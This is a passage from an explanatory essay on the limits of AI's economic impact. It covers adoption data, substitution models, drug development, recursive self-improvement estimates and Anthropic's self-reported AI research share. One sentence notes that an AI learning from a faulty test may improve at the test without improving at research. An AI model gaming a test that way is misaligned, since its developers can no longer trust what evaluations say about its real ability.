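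The US Census Bureau has better data on how many businesses use AI at all. It sends a survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). In November 2025 it broadened its question from AI used in "producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function (Federal Reserve 2026), so earlier figures aren't comparable with later ones. From December to early May, the share of businesses using AI was between 17% and 20% (U.S. Census Bureau 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*). A chart of the same survey by the consultancy Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, shows a rise from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in late September and early October 2026. At that pace, half of American businesses would be using AI by late 2029.

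Estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on who is counted. In Willison's chart, the share using AI is 40.7% among businesses with at least 250 employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when weighted by employment. In Allen (2026), *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, about 41% of individuals reported using generative AI for work in November 2025. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers a survey of 2,473 graduates of a Goldman Sachs business course, in which 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations.

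AI is spreading much faster than electric motors did, but most companies still use it lightly. Narayanan and Kapoor note that 40% of American adults used generative AI in 2024, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

### How the limit could loosen

A company doesn't have to change if a new one can replace it. New firms could organise themselves around AI from the start, much as the fast-growing industries built their factories around electricity. They can also get around rules that protect older firms. Uber began carrying passengers in many cities without taxi licences, and the price of a New York taxi permit fell from more than $1 million in 2014 to less than $200,000 a few years later. But replacement can be slow. Thirty years after Amazon opened, online shops made only about 16% of American retail sales. Replacement also works poorly where there is no room for a competitor,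 as with water supply, because a city won't usually lay a second network of pipes.

On his blog Noahpinion, Smith points out that AI is a kind of capital, so people can produce more of it by investing more, whereas the supply of human minds depends on the birth rate. That could help governments as well as companies. A poor city that can't hire enough engineers, accountants and inspectors could use AI to do their work, which would help the city find leaks and fraud even if it did nothing about the general.

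Machines might also process permits and negotiate better than people, but the gain depends on what causes the delay. If a building permit takes 12 months and officials spend two of them reading documents, a machine that read the documents instantly would still leave ten months of hearings and appeals. An AI negotiator might shorten the appeals by finding a deal the neighbours would accept, but it would face the problems described earlier, such as people hiding how much they would settle for. In the persuasion experiments, AI changed more minds than professionals did, but most of the effect faded within months.

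Rivalry between states could loosen the limit more suddenly. *AI is not normal technology* argues that effects that are gradual at first need not stay gradual, and that the West can't safely slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks. A government that fears losing a war may drop rules it would otherwise spend years revising, especially for weapons and other things it controls directly.

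That speed might not last. Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, warns that centralised control by China's government or a few large technology companies could stifle AI's economic potential. He notes that the Soviet Union went from rapid growth to collapse. A central authority can introduce a known technology quickly, but a failing project may continue for years if nobody dares to report the failure.

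### Would copies of an AI coordinate better?

Genewein and colleagues see large collectives of AI agents as one possible route to superintelligence. They extrapolate from recent trends that computing power could grow ten-billion-fold. For every AI instance that can run today, ten billion could then run, which is more than the number of people alive. Such a collective would avoid some human problems. New members would need no training, and copies wouldn't have to compete for promotion or protect their pensions.

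But copies of the same AI wouldn't necessarily work towards the same goal. A copy representing the water company and one representing its customers would have different instructions, and they would have to bargain just as their employers do. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) describes law as a set of tools for coordinating agents with incompatible goals. Copies with different owners would probably need something similar. A single owner who controlled all the copies could settle their disputes, provided that the copies obeyed.

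Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. If any two copies' errors have a correlation of $r$, averaging the estimates of $n$ copies is only as good as averaging

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones. With $r=0.2$, a thousand copies are worth about five independent estimates. Adding a system with different training would help more than adding another thousand copies. Human organisations have this problem too, but their members at least grew up with different experiences.

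Communication would get easier but would still take effort. If each of 1,000 copies read a report from every other copy, they would read 999,000 reports between them. If they reported in groups of ten to coordinators, who summarised the results for higher coordinators, there would be only 1,110 reports to read. But each summary would leave something out, which was Hayek's complaint about the statistics that reach a central planner. Machines read so fast that they could use larger groups and longer summaries than people can, but a big enough collective would still need some kind of hierarchy.

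### Delay that protects people

Some delays exist for good reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the software company Epic that was supposed to warn hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it was partly copying doctors' diagnoses. Longer trials in hospitals could have revealed this before doctors relied on the tool.

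Financial markets sometimes pause trading on purpose, to give people time to find out what is happening. In May 2010 American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Automated trading is thought to have contributed to the crash. Regulators responded with new "circuit breakers", which pause trading after a sharp fall.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how likely the change is to go wrong. Suppose a city is considering a new system that has a 90% chance of producing benefits worth £10 million a year and a 10% chance of causing £200 million of damage, and a one-year test would show which. On average, skipping the test would gain £9 million in earlier benefits and lose £20 million in damage, so the city should wait. If a superintelligence had designed the system and the chance of failure were only 1%, the average gain would be £9.9 million and the average loss £2 million, so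 the city should skip the test. But people would need good evidence that the risk was 1%, and they could get much of that evidence only by testing the superintelligence's earlier designs.

Other delays don't protect anyone. According to Persuasion's *Medical Research Is Hopelessly Caught*, Australia runs clinical trials 2.5 to 3 times faster and more cheaply than the United States, and has seen no increase in harm to volunteers over 30 years.

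Delay also gives people time to object. In slides based on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan asks whether a government's legitimacy comes from its procedures or its competence. If competence is enough, a city could let a superintelligence plan its water pipes and skip the public hearings, but if procedures matter in themselves, skipping the hearings would wrong the people whose streets were dug up, even if the plan were perfect.

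## How the limits combine: drug development and AI research as cases

A city gets clean water only if somebody plans the pipes, wins the residents' consent and digs up the streets. Economists call such inputs *complementary* because each raises the value of the others, and plenty of one can't make up for a lack of another. Most of what people hope to get from a superintelligence also depends on several inputs, so the value of a superintelligence depends on how far intelligence can replace the rest.

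### How easily intelligence replaces other inputs

Let $I$ be the amount of intelligence, $P$ everything else that a task needs, and $Y$ the result. If the two inputs have equal weight, a standard formula is

$$Y=\left[\tfrac12I^{\rho}+\tfrac12P^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}.$$

The number $\rho$, which is at most 1, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose $I$ and $P$ both start at 1 and only $I$ grows.

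| $\rho$ | Result when intelligence grows 100-fold | Most that any growth in intelligence can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| −3 (the estimate for software, from Demirer and colleagues) | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| −1 | 1.98 | 2 |
| −0.2 | 6 | 32 |
| 0 (where the formula becomes $\sqrt{IP}$) | 10 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 30 | No limit |

The case $\rho=-1$ is like a job with two equally long stages, done one after the other. Speeding up only the first stage can at most halve the total time, even if that stage becomes instant.

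Two people can therefore agree that AI will become 100 times more capable and still disagree about whether the result will be 2 or 30 times better. A negative $\rho$ guarantees a limit, but that limit can be high. When $\rho$ is −0.2, the limit is 32 times the starting point, which would be an enormous improvement in most fields.

### Intelligence saturation

Kording and Marinescu (2025) build a model of the whole economy around this formula in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*. They divide work into an intelligence sector, where people can do everything remotely, and a physical sector, where a person or machine has to be present. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, although both take a lot of thought. In the model, AI can eventually do all the work in the intelligence sector, while robots replace people much more slowly in the physical sector. The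 intelligence sector may be large, since 60% of workers could work from home at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic.

In the main version of the model, the two sectors are complementary. More intelligence reduces waste in how people use their hands and machines, until none is left. Kording and Marinescu call this *intelligence saturation*. In *Intelligence saturation*, Kording compares it to baseball, where a player with an infinitely clever brain still couldn't reach every ball, because an arm moves only so fast.

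Wages in this version rise and then fall, because AI makes workers more productive but also crowds them into physical jobs. If AI capacity doubles every six months, wages instead rise and then level off. If intelligence can easily replace physical work, output can keep growing without limit. Depending on $\rho$, the same model can produce either the explosive growth that many AI researchers expect or the modest growth that many economists expect.

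Kording and Marinescu took $\rho$ from Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval's 2021 study of how easily American manufacturers replace workers with equipment. The study's estimates correspond to a $\rho$ between about −1 and −0.4, which in the equal-weight formula would limit the gain to between 2 and 5 times. But nobody knows whether thinking replaces physical work about as easily as equipment replaces factory workers. Kording writes that people could measure this but that nobody is doing so.

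Their other evidence is that extra intelligence has often achieved less than one might expect. In the 1920s the psychologist Lewis Terman selected children with very high IQs and followed their careers. Many did fairly well, but few were spectacularly successful. Terman had also rejected two future Nobel prize winners because their scores were too low. Computers and communications technology never added more than about one percentage point to annual economic growth. In late 2024 generative AI saved American workers only about 1.4% of their working time.

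This evidence is consistent with saturation but doesn't establish it. Terman's children differed from their classmates much less than a superintelligence would differ from a person. The figure for 2024 could reflect weak models and slow adoption. The evidence from computers is better, because computing power did grow enormously. But those computers could do only some kinds of thinking, so the remaining shortage may have been of other kinds of thinking rather than of physical inputs.

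### Research as a list of tasks

Jones applies the same idea to research. He treats a research project as a long list of tasks, some done by people and others by machines, which include telescopes and centrifuges as well as computers. A number like $\rho$ again measures how badly a slow task holds up the rest, and he sets it at −1 in his main examples. Machines start with a third of the research budget.

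If those machines became infinitely good at what they already do, research would go only 2.25 times as fast. Better software doesn't make a telescope bigger, so AI might improve only some of the machines. If it could improve only half of them, research would go 1.44 times as fast.

The gains are larger if AI also takes over tasks from people. Let $h$ be the share of today's human tasks that people still do. If machines are infinitely good at everything else, research speeds up by a factor of

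$$\frac{1}{\left(\tfrac23h\right)^2}.$$

The square appears because removing a task leaves fewer tasks to hold up the project and gives each remaining task more of the budget. The speed-up is 4 if AI takes over a quarter of the human tasks, 9 if it takes over half, and 225 if it takes over nine tenths. Being able to do the last few tasks therefore speeds up the project far more than doing the first few extremely well.

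The speed-up of 225 also assumes infinitely good telescopes, centrifuges and buildings. If half of the spending on machines goes on such things and AI does not improve them, the same model gives a speed-up of about 18.

Jones uses the model to test Amodei's picture of millions of AI geniuses in a data centre. If people have to do more than about half of today's human research tasks outside a computer, even an unlimited supply of geniuses couldn't make research ten times faster.

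The evidence for −1 comes mainly from a 2019 study in which Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones examined how a team's results depend on its individual members. In each of the hundreds of scientific and technological fields they studied, their estimate was negative, typically about −1. These estimates measure how well one researcher makes up for another, but a machine may make up for a researcher more or less easily.

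Jones, an economist, also points out that his computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists don't understand the economy thousands of times better than they used to. This is good evidence that arithmetic wasn't the binding limit in economics, but much weaker evidence about machines that could also choose the questions and design the studies.

### When the other inputs grow too

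The main objection to both models is that $P$ doesn't stay fixed, because people use intelligence to create new inputs and find new methods. AlphaFold, for example, replaced months of laboratory work on a protein with a calculation. Kording and Marinescu accept that technology may gradually turn physical tasks into virtual ones, which would make intelligence a better substitute. A reader of Kording's post adds that today's robots may be limited by their intelligence rather than their hardware. If so, better AI would make existing robots more useful almost immediately.

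With $\rho=-1$ and unlimited intelligence, $Y=2P$, so doubling $P$ doubles $Y$. Kording and Marinescu report that the capital used in the American economy grew by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024. At that rate, it roughly doubles in 20 years. If better robots and factories raised the rate to 15% a year, it would grow about 16-fold in the same time.

Growth in physical equipment has been much slower than growth in AI. An industrial robot cost more than $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 thirty years later, while the price of having a language model do a given task has recently halved about every six months. But people designed those robots and the factories that built them, so the comparison doesn't show how fast a superintelligence could improve physical equipment. The saturation argument is therefore strong for the next few years, when laboratories and factories will mostly be the ones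 that exist now, but weaker for the next few decades.

### Drug development

Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, and people spend four of those years thinking: choosing what the drug should act on, designing it, planning the trials and analysing the results. They spend the other eight making the drug, testing it and waiting. Instant thinking would cut the total by a third, to eight years.

Most drugs fail, however. If one programme in ten succeeds, each approved drug takes ten programmes. The table shows the total years of work per approved drug, first if failed programmes run for the full 12 years and then, more realistically, if they stop halfway. It assumes that the thinking is spread evenly through each programme.

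| Change | Failures run to the end | Failures stop halfway |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 years | 66 years |
| Instant thinking | 80 years | 44 years |
| One in three succeeds | 36 years | 24 years |
| Both | 24 years | 16 years |

Raising the success rate saves far more work than instant thinking does, but a successful programme would still take 12 years. Patients would benefit because more programmes would succeed. If five companies each try to treat the same disease, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41% when each has a one in ten chance, and 87% when each has a one in three chance.

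These made-up figures are close to the real ones. According to the American trade association BIO, about 8% of the drugs that entered human trials between 2011 and 2020 were approved, taking 10.5 years on average from the first trial to approval. The biggest obstacle was the second of the three stages of trials, usually the first serious test of whether a drug works, which only 29% of drugs got through.

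Choosing drug targets better before the trials can improve those odds. In 2024 Eric Minikel and colleagues found that a drug is 2.6 times as likely to succeed if there is human genetic evidence that its target affects the disease. Any clever drug designer could use this advantage, but only because researchers had already collected DNA and medical records from hundreds of thousands of people.

#### Drugs designed with AI

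Early results for AI-designed drugs are encouraging but few. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found in 2024 that 21 of 24 such drugs had passed the first stage of trials and four of ten had passed the second. If the later stages went as they usually do, about 18% would reach approval, more than twice the normal rate. But with only ten drugs tested, the true success rate in the second stage could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

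Rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs, is one of the furthest advanced drugs designed with AI. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, says it used AI to choose the target and design the drug, and had a candidate within 18 months. In 2025 researchers published a 12-week trial with 71 patients. Those on the highest dose gained 98 millilitres of lung capacity on average, while those on a placebo lost 20. Only 18 patients took that dose, so the drug still needed larger and longer trials. When the trial was published, the project was about six years old, and most of that time had passed since the drug was designed.

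AI can also pick a drug that doesn't work. In 2025 the company Recursion gave up on REC-994, a drug it had found with the help of machine learning and tested as a treatment for a disease of the brain's blood vessels. Early signs of a benefit had disappeared when patients took the drug for longer.

#### What the COVID-19 vaccines showed

The eight years that would remain if thinking were instant could also be shortened. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and Moderna had settled on the design of its vaccine two days later. The first volunteer received it in March. American regulators authorised it on 18 December, 342 days after the genome was published. The fastest vaccine development before that, for mumps, had taken about four years.

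Moderna designed the vaccine so quickly because researchers had already done much of the thinking. They had spent years on vaccines of the same type, and work on a related virus had shown how to hold the crucial protein in the right shape. Even an instant design would have saved only two of the 342 days.

Most of the time saved in developing Covid-19 vaccines came from money and organisation. Governments paid companies to make doses before anyone knew whether they worked. Companies overlapped trials that they would normally have run one after another, and regulators examined the data as they arrived. The virus also spread so fast that a trial with 30,000 people produced a clear answer in less than four months. A superintelligence might help governments organise the same effort for other diseases, but it would still have to wait much longer for results from a trial for a cancer that takes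 five years to return.

HIV is the opposite case. Scientists identified the virus in the early 1980s, but four decades of well-funded research and several large trials have not produced a vaccine. HIV mutates quickly and hides inside cells, and nobody has found a vaccine design that copes with both. Better ideas may well be the binding limit here, so instant thinking could help more than additional factories.

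### AI research and the intelligence explosion

AI researchers mostly write code and run experiments on computers. Unlike drug developers, they don't have to wait for patients or grow cells, so AI might be able to take over nearly all of their work. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine smarter than any person could design an even better machine, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. People now usually call this process *recursive self-improvement*.

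In a 2017 essay, Chollet objected that science already improves itself, since scientists use their discoveries to build tools that lead to more discoveries. Yet he thinks science advances at a roughly steady pace, even though the number of scientists and the money they spend have grown exponentially. The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that one slow part of a process can hold up all the others, that physical resources run out, and that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady gains in performance, for example in chess ratings.

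The best evidence for this view is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. For decades, chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Bloom and colleagues estimate that by the 2010s, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found similar declines in research productivity in farming and medicine.

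Genewein and colleagues reply that AI researchers would be much easier to multiply than human ones. If the computing power available for AI keeps growing about tenfold a year, as they extrapolate, it could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months. They grant that this estimate covers only the researchers' thinking, not the experiments they would also need.

Chollet's comparison with science has the same weakness as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about tools. Scientists' brains stayed much the same while their tools improved, but AI research could make the researchers themselves more intelligent. The history of science is therefore a poor guide to whether an intelligence explosion would happen, though this doesn't prove that one would.

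Adding more AI researchers may also help less than their number suggests. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that the more agents and computing power a company applies to a problem, the more effort it loses to friction and repetition. It predicts that progress will be closer to linear than exponential. This fits the earlier point that copies of the same system tend to make the same mistakes, though a mix of different systems would lose less effort.

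### DeepMind's list of bottlenecks

Genewein and colleagues list seven things that could slow AI down on the way from human level to superintelligence, and what might counter each.

| Bottleneck | Possible counter |
|---|---|
| Good training data run out | Simulations, and data that AI systems produce themselves |
| Money, chips and energy can't grow fast enough | Income from AI, and more efficient AI |
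| Large neural networks turn out to be the wrong method | New methods, which AI could help to find |
| Research gets harder | More capable and cheaper AI researchers |
| AI trained on human ideas can't form new concepts | Large groups of AI systems, or learning from direct experience |
| Nobody can reliably test abilities beyond human level | AI that helps to write and mark the tests |
| Governments or companies deliberately slow down | Commercial pressure and rivalry between countries |

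Most of these counters rely on AI, so they work only if AI becomes good enough before the bottleneck stops progress. Genewein and colleagues don't claim to know whether that will happen in each case, but they think the growing difficulty of research may be only a minor obstacle if AI systems become useful researchers first.

They illustrate the problem of new concepts by imagining a modern AI model trained only on scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model would arrive at general relativity. That seems right, but human scientists also needed more than two centuries of new observations to get there. So the example is better evidence that new concepts need new observations than that AI can't form them.

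Testing looks like the hardest problem to get around. A computer can check a mathematical proof that no person fully understands, but there is no similar check on whether an AI chooses experiments well. A system that learns from a faulty test may get better at the test without getting better at research. Genewein and colleagues call this one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement.

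### How strong the feedback is

The most careful attempt so far to estimate the strength of this feedback is by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and chips stopped growing. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In their model, progress accelerates by itself if

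$$a\times b\times c>1.$$

- $a$ is how much AI algorithms improve, in percentage terms, when research effort grows by 1%. They put it at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
- $b$ is how much each extra point of capability adds to research effort.
- $c$ is how many points better algorithms add. They estimate it at 6.5, which means that making algorithms three times as efficient adds about 7 points.

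The condition is therefore met if $b$ is more than about 0.15, so that each extra point adds about 15% to research effort.

Nobody has measured $b$ directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, AI had little clear effect on programmers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's own staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is $4^{1/16}\approx1.09$, or about 9% per point.

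On these figures, a gain of one point leads to research that adds another 0.56 points, which leads to another 0.32, and so on. The gains shrink each time and add up to about 2.3 points, so the feedback more than doubles the original improvement but doesn't make it grow without limit. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar "reproduction number". When it is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one. The number could pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress can also be fast when it is below 1.

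The result depends heavily on two uncertain inputs. The fourfold gain is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. In another survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from about threefold to tenfold a year. The table shows how many further points each point would add under different assumptions, if research effort still triples each year.

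| Productivity gain from AI | Algorithms improve threefold a year | Algorithms improve tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Fourfold | 0.56 | 1.18 |

With the highest figure for both, the feedback would already be self-sustaining. That combination is unlikely because even the fourfold gain is probably too high, but the calculation doesn't leave a large margin for error.

The feedback also seems to be getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In a 2026 note for METR, which evaluates AI systems, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, because they don't find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming.

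Even feedback above the threshold might not last. Suppose training an AI model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can make only one of them cheaper. Once that process is almost free, the total cost has almost halved and can't fall much further until somebody improves the other one. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They also think AI might become much better at tasks with quick, clear answers, such as improving code, without making similar progress on other tasks.

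Experiments could continue to limit the pace of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing for the final training of its models and most of the rest for experiments. If better ideas can't replace experiments, a shortage of chips would slow AI researchers as a shortage of patients slows drug developers. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to estimate how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other in AI research, but their results were inconclusive, so the most important number is still unknown, as it is in Kording and Marinescu's model.

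### What Anthropic reports about its own research

Anthropic has begun to publish figures on how much of its AI research Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company rates this work from 0, where AI isn't involved, to 5, where AI works without people. At level 3, Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By August 2026, more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or higher, and 26% was at level 4, up from less than 1% in February. None was at level 5.

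Anthropic reported all of these figures itself, and it has reasons to want its AI to look impressive. It based them on internal records, such as messages between staff, and used AI to help judge the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks.

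Claude can do a large share of the work without making research much faster. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest went no faster, Anthropic's research would speed up by a factor of only $1/0.74$, or about 1.35. Claude presumably speeds up some of the remaining work too. But Anthropic has reported finding no sustained doubling in its pace of progress, which is what one would expect if people still hold up much of the process.

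As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Human judgement about what to research may be another bottleneck, though perhaps not for long. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions by Claude and by human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the researchers about half of the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. However, Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and choosing well between two next steps is only a small part of a good research programme.
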